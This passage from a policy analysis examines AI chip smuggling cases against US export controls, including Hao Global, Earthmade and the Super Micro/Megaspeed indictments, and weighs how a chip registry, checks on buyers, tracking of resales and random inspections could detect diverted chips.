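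The Hao Global case involved far more chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global LLC, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The company had been dormant since 2014, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). It started buying in October 2024 and agreed to purchase 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying the company had "virtually no assets or resources". More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

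The seller was Lenovo, a large computer company. The Wire China, a business magazine, reconstructed two of the orders from court documents. In October 2024 Hsu told Lenovo that 60 circuit boards, each able to hold eight H100s, were for a user in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, and the boards left for Hong Kong in November. If the boards were full, they held 480 chips, enough to exceed a 10^24 cap in 60 days. For a later order of 2,400 chips, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user, but the deposit came from Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong.

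Agents from BIS, the US export control agency, stopped the first batch of that later order in Atlanta in February 2025. In May somebody told investigators about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and an undercover agent visited two days later. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme, and the company says Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. A court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. Two other men charged in the investigation had pleaded not guilty when The Wire China reported on the case.

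Click2Houston reports that about $50 million worth of restricted technology reached China before the arrests. At Hao Global's average price of about $23,000 per chip, that is roughly 2,200 chips, which could exceed a 10^25 FLOP cap in a little over four months.

### An order that the seller questioned

Checks by the companies involved stopped one pair of orders. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a California company in October 2023 for a buyer in Thailand, at a price of about $170 million. Of these servers, 600 contained controlled chips. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, but prosecutors allege that he, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly meant to send them there. At around $227,000 each, the servers probably held eight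 chips apiece. That would make 4,800 controlled chips, enough to exceed a 10^25 FLOP cap in two months if they were H100s.

The seller received more than $20 million in January 2024, but its staff were becoming suspicious. When English asked them to add Zheng and Kelly to an email about a compliance review, they noticed that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February the chips' manufacturer tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't, and the sale fell through. In April English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that order also failed.

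CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the seller was probably Supermicro, which prosecutors have not accused of wrongdoing in this case. Supermicro's co-founder faces charges in a separate case, in which the Department of Justice alleges that a pass-through company hid the real customers. The accusations against English, Zheng and Kelly come from criminal complaints issued in March 2026. In May, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

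### A dealer with a real business

Earthmade Computer, of City of Industry, California, would have looked much more convincing than Janford or Hao Global. Its website offers a wide range of servers and several Nvidia products, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. He is under indictment for smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (Department of Justice, 2026). The charges remain allegations.

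MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Lui and others bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and gave the manufacturers false documents about who would use them. The servers allegedly went to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and from there to China. Two Malaysian companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

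One order was for 27 servers, at about $7.6 million in total. At that price, $300 million would buy around 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips at eight per server. If all of them were H100s, they could exceed a training cap of 10^26 operations in a little under a year.

Kovar doesn't report how American investigators discovered the scheme. But prosecutors allege that in March 2024 one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian official to say that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If so, the official was told the real destination in writing about two months after the order and two and a half years before the arrest.

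### Chinese universities and their suppliers

The organisation that ends up with the chips may be open about it. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for purchases of restricted Nvidia chips. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

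The sellers were often regional dealers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a C4ADS fact sheet on the same contracts. Many of the contracts also covered a long list of other goods, which made the chips harder to spot. In one of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, bought four A100s. Its supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026.

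Fifty-six chips spread across several cities do not threaten any of the proposed caps, but C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, over about six months, and says the true number is almost certainly higher. The contracts are also imperfect evidence of smuggling, since a dealer could be selling stock that entered China before the controls began.

These purchases suggest that the false entry is often in the middle of the chain. A university that publishes its contracts is making little effort to hide its purchases, so someone probably lied earlier, to an exporter or a server maker. If a registry covered both countries, officials could look up the serial numbers of the university's chips and question the last recorded owner.

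### What a registry would have changed

Lenovo described its dealings with Hao Global as a standard domestic sale. Export records don't cover domestic sales, but a registry would have. In October 2024 officials would have seen 480 H100s go to a company with no history of buying chips, and they would have expected an arrival report from a site in the United States. If the stated end user was a real American company, it would have denied having the chips, and if it was invented, it would have had no site to report from.

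The report would have had to come quickly, because the chips left the country within about a month. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues asks governments to update their registers only every 90 days. Even a late report would have been useful, because in January 2025 Hsu was paying the deposit on 2,400 more chips, and officials could have blocked that sale until Hao Global explained where the first 480 were.

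A registry of completed sales would have added nothing in the case of the Thai orders, because it would not have recorded sales that fell through. Sellers could also report the orders they refuse, so that a buyer who fails one company's review can't simply try another. In the Earthmade case, Malaysia's participation would have mattered most. An American register would have listed the servers at an address in Malaysia, but only a register that Malaysian officials also updated could have included what one of them had allegedly learned by email.

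All this assumes that the buyer files honest reports or none. A buyer who signs a false end-user certificate will presumably sign a false arrival report too. Officials therefore need to check each entry against evidence that doesn't come from the buyer.

### Checks on the buyer

Officials could make several such checks from company filings, electricity contracts and bank records, without visiting in person. The table applies the checks to the four cases.

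| Check | Janford Realtor | Hao Global | Thai companies | Earthmade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the company | not known | no alarm | not known | not known |
| Recent activity and line of business | alarm | alarm | not known | no alarm |
| Power and floor space at the declared site | probably an alarm | probably an alarm | probably an alarm | only if applied to its customers |
| Shared people and addresses | not known | not known | alarm | not known |
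| Source of payment | alarm | alarm | not known | probably no alarm |

A company's age is the weakest of these checks. Hao Global was at least ten years old when it started buying chips, while many honest AI start-ups buy their first servers within a year or two of opening. Recent activity is better evidence, since tax or payroll records would probably have shown that Hao Global had done almost nothing for a decade.

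Janford's line of business was an obvious clue. US Attorney Greg Kehoe called its exports "a round peg in a square hole" in FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. One defendant allegedly tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty", so a registry should also keep former names. Checking a buyer's line of business would raise false alarms about companies that change trade, as CoreWeave did when it moved from mining cryptocurrency to renting out AI chips. Officials could resolve most of these by calling the company and checking its accounts.

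The check on power and floor space is probably the most useful for the effort it takes. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kW at full load, before cooling, so Hao Global's 7,032 chips could have needed nearly 10 MW with cooling. Click2Houston reports that the company gave vacant office suites as its business addresses. But Hsu claimed to be buying for other companies, so officials would have had to check the end users' sites instead.

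Many honest small buyers have no suitable building either, because they rent space in someone else's data centre. They would only have to name the data centre, and its operator could confirm the contract. The check's weakness is that the chips may never reach the site, even if it has enough room and power for them.

A search for shared people could have linked the two Thai orders, since English allegedly placed both. Searching for shared addresses would produce many more false alarms, because accountants and company-formation agents let thousands of clients use their addresses. One building in Wilmington, Delaware, is the legal address of more than 200,000 companies.

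Officials should check whether the payer is the declared end user or a company with an obvious reason to pay on its behalf. In January 2025, Hao Global took a deposit from a customer and paid its own supplier the same amount two days later, which is normal for a dealer. The deposit was suspicious because it came from a logistics company in Hong Kong, while the declared end user was an AI company in Thailand. Foreign money is weak evidence by itself, because many start-ups have foreign investors.

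Lenovo probably couldn't have made this comparison, because the money it received came from Hsu. Officials would need access to bank records to make it, which is much more intrusive than keeping a list of chip owners. Earthmade would probably still have passed, because both the money and, on paper, the customers came from Malaysia. Catching it would have required finding out who was paying the Malaysian companies.

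Even good checks produce mostly false alarms when nearly all buyers are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 small companies buy AI chips in a year and 20 are fronts. A check that flags 80% of the fronts and 5% of the honest companies would produce 16 correct alarms and 499 false ones. Only about one alarm in 32 would be correct, but two or three officials could review them all if each handled one per working day.

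Officials could wait for a second check of the same quality to raise an alarm before delaying a sale. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, this would delay sales to about 13 fronts and 25 honest companies. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because an honest company that is six months old is also likely to have a foreign investor, have no premises and use its accountant's address. The delays would therefore fall repeatedly on the same kind of buyer.

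### Rules on identity and ownership

"Know your customer" rules require banks to find out who their customers are and who owns them. Chip sellers already have some similar duties. C4ADS notes that BIS requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain and has published warning signs for resellers and distributors. It thinks enforcement is still patchy and recommends stronger, more consistent checks on intermediaries.

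Erich Grunewald, co-author of the 2023 proposal for a registry of exported chips, made a similar point to The Wire China, saying that Nvidia could investigate its own customers perfectly and still lose track of its chips if a server maker didn't do the same. The failed Thai orders are good evidence for having both the seller and the chip manufacturer check buyers, since each found a different problem.

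Beneficial ownership rules would have been of limited help in these cases, because the deception was about whom the companies were buying for. As far as the public accounts show, Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade belonged to the people who ran them, so an ownership register would have given the correct names.

The rules would have helped more with Fortune Global, the Hong Kong company that paid Hsu's deposit. On paper, one person owns it. The Wire China found that Fortune Global's website had been registered with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described it as Shengda's subsidiary. Shengda did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. C4ADS also describes the ownership of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, as opaque.

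Ownership records matter most when one person buys through many companies. If forty companies each bought one eight-chip server, a running total for each buyer would show nothing unusual unless officials knew that the same person controlled all forty companies. In 2021 Congress ordered a national register of beneficial owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

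A buyer that fails a review can simply form a new company. In most American states this takes a few days and a few hundred dollars, and a relative or paid stand-in can pose as the owner. When the first Thai company failed its review, English allegedly returned with another within months. Lennart Heim told The Wire China that sellers should investigate their customers more thoroughly, but that some smuggling will always continue and stopping all of it would cost too much.

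Setting up a company is easier than finding a powered data centre whose operator will vouch for the buyer. A registry could therefore limit an unproven buyer to, say, 16 chips until the operator of the declared site confirmed their arrival. A violator relying on new companies would then need 20 of them to collect 320 chips, 2,000 for 32,000 and 20,000 for 320,000.

Shell companies are a practical way to evade a cap of 10^24, because setting up twenty of them costs almost nothing compared with $10 million worth of chips. They are much less practical at 10^26 and above, where each of several thousand companies would need a plausible owner, source of money and site. Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense. That is believable for 32,000 chips but less so for 320, which fit in forty servers.

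Heim also doubts that schemes like Hao Global's could supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that developers need for the most advanced models. About 45 purchases the size of Hao Global's would be needed to collect the 320,000 H100s that could break a 10^27 cap in 90 days. The limit would also slow honest newcomers. A start-up that ordered 64 chips would receive 16 and wait for the other 48 until the data centre confirmed the first delivery.

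## Resale and second-hand chips

Even thorough checks on a chip's first buyer don't show who will own it after a resale. A company may buy chips honestly, register them correctly and sell them three years later to a buyer unknown to the manufacturer.

The first seller of a chip is usually a large company with a reputation to lose, but a reseller may be a failed start-up that will never sell another chip. The manufacturer takes no part in a resale, so it has no invoice for officials to compare, and the old and new owners have the duty to report. Double reporting works when the buyer and seller have different reasons to tell the truth. In an illicit resale, neither has a reason to, because the seller usually gets a higher price and the buyer gets chips that officials believe are somewhere else.

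### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed resale when the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about smuggling on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He explained that Nvidia sells to computer companies, which sell to data centres and clouds, with "sources of leakages" along the path (The News International, *Nvidia chips may be smuggled, says Jensen Huang*, 2026). He said the leak was probably at Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

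The phrase fits the Hao Global case quite well. Nvidia sold to Lenovo, Lenovo sold to Hao Global, and Hao Global sold to a customer in Shenzhen. But Huang also had an obvious interest in describing the problem as three sales away from Nvidia, and Nvidia could have asked more questions about the companies nearer to it.

A company that one seller refuses to supply can still get chips from others. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Megaspeed denies smuggling. On 8 December prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and others. The charges have not been proven.

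In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone and calls for industry and government to work together. He doesn't propose a registry, but his admission supports the case for one, because a government, unlike Nvidia, can demand the sales records of Nvidia's customers' customers.

### The lawful second-hand market

Most resale is legal. Cloud companies sell old chips to free up space and electricity for new ones, and refurbishers test and repair the old ones. When a company fails, its administrator or lenders sell its assets, and some AI cloud companies have borrowed heavily against their chips. A change in the law can also prompt owners to sell. After the US restricted remote access in November 2026, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026,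 *No Red Flags*).

Online marketplaces now handle some of this trade. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes a marketplace that opened in July to match buyers with suppliers of used and refurbished hardware. Compute Exchange said requests had ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. Requests may not lead to sales, and the company has a reason to make the market sound large. Still, a single order of 32,000 H100s would be enough to exceed a 10^26 FLOP cap in 90 days.

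There seems to be no reliable public total for used AI chips sold each year. Nvidia had shipped about four million chips of the H100's generation by October 2025. If owners resold a tenth of them each year, 400,000 would change hands, more than enough to exceed a training cap of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

Prices are easier to find. The table combines asking prices from Stoa, another marketplace (*The market behind AI hardware*), with cloud rental rates from a Korean news article (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). Stoa's prices are undated and don't separate new chips from used ones, so they are only a rough guide.

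| Chip | Asking price | Rent per hour, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $9,490 | not given |
| H100 | $25,860 | $3.28 |
| H200 | $33,850 | $4.56 |
| B200 | $43,860 | $6.75 |

The H100's rent had risen 22% in a month, four years after its launch, apparently because companies couldn't get enough newer chips. By mid-October, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Even at $2.74, an H100 rented out all year would earn about $24,000 before electricity and other costs, nearly as much as Stoa's asking price. An owner's report of scrapping a working H100 at these prices would therefore be suspicious.

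Investors disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. Cloud companies generally spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, and the investor Michael Burry has argued that big technology companies assume too long a life for their AI chips. Recent rental prices support the companies' assumption. The chips can probably keep working for even longer. If 5% fail each year, as Fist and Grunewald estimated for heavily used chips, about 74% will still work after six years and 60% after ten. Most businesses will retire them sooner because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, but someone training a forbidden model may not care much about power costs. A registry would therefore have to track each chip for a decade or more, probably through several owners.

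### The grey market in China

The best-documented illicit resale is in China, where it is legal to sell chips that the US has restricted, so sellers can advertise and journalists can find them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the main investigations.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips to sell each month. The New York Times reported in August that nearly 100 shops claimed to sell restricted chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. These counts are a poor guide to the number of chips, since several shops can advertise the same stock and some may have none. Researchers have nevertheless based smuggling estimates on them.

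Reported orders range from six chips to 4,800. One student handled six A100s. A vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another vendor described an order of 2,000. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for an electrical appliance company, and another, called Mike, sold 4,800 for $230 million. If the 4,800 were all H100s, as Epoch AI's conversion implies, their buyer could have exceeded a 10^25 cap in two months. Three hundred H100s would exceed a 10^24 cap in a little over three months.

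The Financial Times reported a much larger trade in 2025, with more than $1 billion of chips reaching China between April and July, after the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, with the computing power of 44,000 H100s. One buyer with all of them could exceed a cap of 10^26 operations in about 65 days. A single seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million. Investigators could pursue a few sellers of that size individually, but not every shop with a dozen chips.

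Prices have risen since. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with five-year-old A100s were selling for as much as $82,000 in June 2026, triple their earlier price. If each server held eight chips, that was about $10,000 per chip, close to Stoa's price. The premium on the newest chips is far higher. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that prices reached up to $3.4 million per server in November, five to six times the American price. High prices are a sign that enforcement has made chips scarce, but they also give every lawful owner of a B300 server outside China a reason to sell it.

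Chips can pass through companies outside the chip business before they reach their user. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor. The distributor apparently bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, they exist because someone wanted to borrow money and the lender wanted to know that the collateral was real. Loan documents could therefore give a registry evidence about later owners that doesn't depend on those owners' willingness to report.

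The trade also includes small shipments. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

### Collecting 3,200 chips, eight at a time

Suppose a registry ignores purchases of eight chips or fewer, the exemption that Fist and Grunewald suggested for exports. A buyer could then acquire 3,200 H100s without anyone having to file a report, by buying four used eight-chip servers a week for 100 weeks, each from a different owner. The chips would cost about $83 million at Stoa's price and would be enough to break a 10^25 FLOP cap in 90 days.

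The buyer might start training before the last server arrives. If each server joined the run on arrival, the run would pass 10^24 FLOP after about 16 weeks and 10^25 after 51 weeks, at 40% utilisation. In practice, adding machines to a run is awkward and would cause some delay. The run would take more than three years to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which is long enough for several rounds of checks.

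Some rules would catch this buyer almost at once, and others never would:

| Rule | Would it reveal the buyer? |
|---|---|
| Report any purchase of more than eight chips | No |
| Each seller reports a customer who has bought more than 16 chips from it | No, because each seller makes only one sale |
| Report every sale, and add up holdings by owner | Yes, at the third server, in the first week |
| Report every sale, and add up holdings by ultimate owner | Yes, even if the buyer uses several companies, provided the ownership records are right |
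| Data-centre operators report all the chips on their sites | Yes, unless the buyer runs the site |
| Owners declare their remaining chips once a year | Only if the sellers name the buyer |

Under the third rule, many honest start-ups would also exceed 16 chips. The consequence for them should be a request to declare their site, not an investigation.

Adding up holdings works only if somebody reports the sales. If all 400 sellers and the buyer reported nothing, officials would have to notice that each seller was eight chips short. That is hard to do from paperwork alone, because at an annual failure rate of 5%, an owner of 160 chips would expect to lose eight a year anyway.

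One solution is to require resales to go through licensed dealers or marketplaces, which would file the transfer reports. Resales would then again involve a third party with a business to protect. Stoa already advertises "verified counterparties" and a record of every step in a trade, so filing reports might add little paperwork. Owners could still sell privately, but doing so would be an offence in itself, so officials wouldn't have to prove what the buyer intended to do with the chips.

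### What happens to gun records after the first sale

American gun tracing is a useful precedent because it has run for decades with records that mostly stop at the first retail buyer. When police recover a gun, they send its make, model and serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). ATF asks the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler received the gun, then asks the wholesaler which shop bought it. The shop looks up the form its customer filled in. Federal law prevents ATF from keeping a central register of gun owners, so its staff must retrace this path for each gun.

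The first part of the system works fairly well. ATF identified a buyer for about 77% of the guns that American police submitted for tracing between 2017 and 2021. Most failures come from things like damaged serial numbers, incomplete descriptions, or guns too old for the records.

The first buyer of a gun is rarely the person who has it when police find it. When ATF knew the names of both, they were the same person only about one time in ten. If that held for all traces that identified a first buyer, fewer than ten of every 100 guns submitted for tracing would lead directly to their last holder. Some of the other guns were stolen, and some were bought for someone else. Private resale explains many of the rest. Federal law generally lets a private owner sell a gun to another resident of the same state without a dealer or a record, although some states require a dealer to handle the sale.

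Chips should be easier to follow than guns. They have far fewer manufacturers and owners, each chip costs much more, and a large cluster needs a site with a lot of power. Guns recovered by police are also much less likely than guns in general to still be with their first buyer, because a gun that stays with its first buyer seldom needs tracing.

Gun tracing is easier in another respect, because a trace starts with a gun that police already have. Officials looking for a hidden cluster have no chip to start from, so they don't know which serial numbers to ask about. They would need to find missing chips by going through the owners' declarations, which are the kind of central record that ATF is not allowed to keep for guns.

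Under US gun law, a licensed dealer that goes out of business must send its sales records to ATF, which can then continue to trace the guns it sold. The rules of a chip registry could require the same of chip dealers. They could also require an insolvent chip owner's administrator to file a full list of the chips' serial numbers before selling anything.

### Rules for later owners

The simplest remedy is to hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, as Shavit and Belfield propose. A transfer should count only when the buyer confirms it. Otherwise, a seller could escape responsibility by naming a buyer who doesn't exist.

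The rule's main advantage is that officials don't have to prove an illicit sale. They only have to show that the owner can't produce the chip. But the fine has to be large enough:

fine > extra profit from the illicit sale ÷ chance of getting caught

At the top Chinese price, an illicit sale of a B300 server brings in about $2.8 million more than a lawful one. To deter sellers, the fine would have to exceed $11 million per server if officials catch one seller in four, or $28 million if they catch one in ten. Microsoft would never risk such a fine, even though it could pay it. Raising the fine beyond what a small company can pay wouldn't further deter its owners unless they were personally liable. The rule also needs an exception for theft, which dishonest owners would try to abuse. Requiring owners to report thefts to the police within a few days would at least make false claims riskier.

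Yearly declarations, in which each owner lists the chips it still has, would mostly catch mistakes and forgotten sales. Large owners could produce them easily, because they already use software that can read serial numbers. But if illicit sales happen evenly through the year, a seller would have an average of six months before having to file a false declaration. Quarterly declarations would cut that to about six weeks, which is still too long for the lowest cap, since 3,200 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in nine days. The declarations would be more useful as evidence, because it is easier to prosecute someone for signing a false list than for failing to file a form.

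To prevent false reports of scrapping, the registry could require a licensed recycler to confirm that a chip was destroyed. Chips returned to the manufacturer under warranty would need their own entry, because the manufacturer may repair them and send them to someone else.

Officials could also compare owners' failure rates. An owner of 10,000 chips with a 5% failure rate would lose about 500 a year, and chance would rarely change that number by more than about 50. Real rates also depend on cooling, chip model and workload. If officials accepted any rate up to 8%, this owner could report 300 working chips as dead each year without raising an alarm, almost enough to break a 10^24 cap in 90 days. A discrepancy of that size hardly matters for caps of 10^26 and above, but at the lower caps officials would have to see the dead chips.

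A refundable deposit would give owners a reason to take old chips to a recycler. The first buyer would pay it, each later buyer would repay the previous owner, and the registry would refund the last owner once a recycler confirmed that the chip had been destroyed. A deposit of $1,000 would probably be enough for chips that no longer work, but it would not stop someone from selling a B300 server to China for an extra $2.8 million. Even a $10,000 deposit would be far too small to prevent such a sale, and it would tie up $200 billion across 20 million chips, costing owners about $500 per chip per year at 5% interest.

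Governments could also buy old chips before anyone else does. Buying all four million chips of the H100's generation would cost around $100 billion at Stoa's H100 price, and the purchases would push that price up. A right to match the highest bid for an insolvent company's chips would be more affordable, and it would cover sellers that fines would hardly deter.

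## Checking the records by inspection

Officials can compare reports, but if the reports agree, somebody still has to check in person that the chips are there. Nobody can inspect 20 million chips, so inspectors would have to pick some at random from the registry. In Shavit's scheme, they would examine a random sample of each company's chips for signs of a forbidden training run. Fist and Grunewald want random inspections for a simpler purpose, to check that exported chips are still with the owner named in the registry.

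Random inspections also give owners a reason to keep the registry accurate, because an owner who has secretly sold a server can't know whether inspectors will ask to see it next.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a share f of the chips in the registry is missing, meaning that the chips aren't where their entries place them. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − f. If inspectors pick n chips, the probability that every one of them is present is (1 − f)^n, so

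probability of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the chips are missing, ten checks have a 40% chance of finding a gap and 59 checks have a 95% chance. When the fraction missing, f, is small, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/f checks.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the registry, so 59 checks are enough for 10,000 chips or for 20 million, as long as 5% are missing. But a violator needs a fixed number of chips, which may be a tiny share of the world's stock. The table shows how many checks would give a 95% chance of finding a gap if just enough chips were missing to break each cap in 90 days.

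| Cap (FLOP) | Missing chips | Share of 20 million | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 1.6% | 186 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 0.16% | about 1,900 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 0.016% | about 18,700 |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.0016% | about 187,000 |

With a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, all these samples would have to be two and a half times as large.

Inspectors could spread the work over several years. About 6,200 checks a year would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one of 3,200 missing chips in the first year, and a 95% chance within three years. That might be good enough against someone slowly building up a stock of chips, but a violator who already had them could finish a 90-day training run long before the third year.

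Many of the gaps would also have innocent causes, such as clerical errors or late reports. If these leave one entry in a hundred out of date, a sample of 18,700 chips will contain about 187 innocent gaps and only about three of the violator's chips. Officials would have to follow up all 190 for the sample to help enforce a cap of 10^25 or below.

### Sampling by site and by owner

Drawing chips at random from the whole registry would send inspectors to thousands of buildings, often to look at a single chip. Picking some buildings and checking many chips in each would be much cheaper, but it can badly reduce the chance of finding anything wrong.

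In a hypothetical registry, 20 million chips are spread across 10,000 sites and 3,200 are missing. Inspectors visit 100 sites at random and check 187 chips at each, or 18,700 in total. If all the missing chips belong to one site, the inspectors have only a 1% chance of visiting it. If eight are missing from each of 400 sites, as they would be after a buyer quietly collected used servers from 400 owners, the inspectors have about an 89% chance of finding a gap. If they instead chose 18,700 chips at random from the full list, they would have a 95% chance of finding a gap in either case.

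A sample of the whole stock also reveals little about any one owner. To have a 95% chance of noticing that a particular company has lost 320 chips, inspectors need to check 93 chips if the company owns 10,000, about 940 if it owns 100,000, and about 9,400 if it owns a million. So 320 missing chips would be hardest to notice at the largest cloud companies, which have the best records and the most to lose.

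A regulator could reasonably concentrate on smaller owners. Epoch AI estimates that five companies hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so about 71% of a random sample would come from them. If the regulator is confident that all the missing chips are among the other 29%, about 5,400 checks there would be as effective as 18,700 across all owners. It should still inspect the five companies occasionally, because it could be wrong and because exempting them would encourage their employees to evade the cap.

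### What inspectors saw in the Super Micro case

All these calculations are valid only if an inspector can tell whether a chip is there, and that condition was not met in the largest smuggling case so far.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that a company in South-East Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer between 2024 and 2025. The manufacturer is Super Micro, although the indictment doesn't name it. Documents named Company-1 as the end user, but prosecutors say most of the servers went to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

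Epoch AI estimates that the whole $2.5 billion represents about 80,000 chips, with the computing power of 141,000 H100s. Used together, the 80,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in just under seven months.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff audited Company-1 and were supposed to see the servers in a rented warehouse. Prosecutors allege that the warehouse held thousands of non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Some of the same replicas were in a warehouse again for a later inspection by the US Commerce Department. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, dates that inspection to December 2025 and adds that one of the men made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit.

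The prosecutors' announcement doesn't give the outcome of either check, so it's unclear how many people the replicas fooled or for how long. Officials were certainly suspicious before the arrests. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment made the allegations public.

Checking the electricity supply might have raised questions sooner, since 80,000 chips need at least 100 MW when they are running. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 also "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. But the servers were supposedly in storage, where they would use no electricity. Stored chips are hard for any registry to check because they have no power bill, customers or rental income that officials could compare with the owner's report. A registry could limit how long chips may stay in storage, or count them as missing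 until an inspector has tested a sample.

### The indictment of 8 December 2026

Prosecutors replaced the March indictment with a broader one in December. The new indictment adds a defendant, Shuwei Shao, and names Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

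The four men's positions on 8 December were as follows:

| Defendant | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | co-founder of Super Micro and former board member | pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | former manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | outside broker and former Super Micro contractor | pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice |
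| Shuwei Shao | owner of a Chinese electronics company | fugitive |

Liaw, Chang and Shao are each charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States. Prosecutors have not proved the allegations in court. They have not charged Megaspeed, Super Micro or Nvidia, but their criminal investigation of Megaspeed continues, according to *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Intelligencer.

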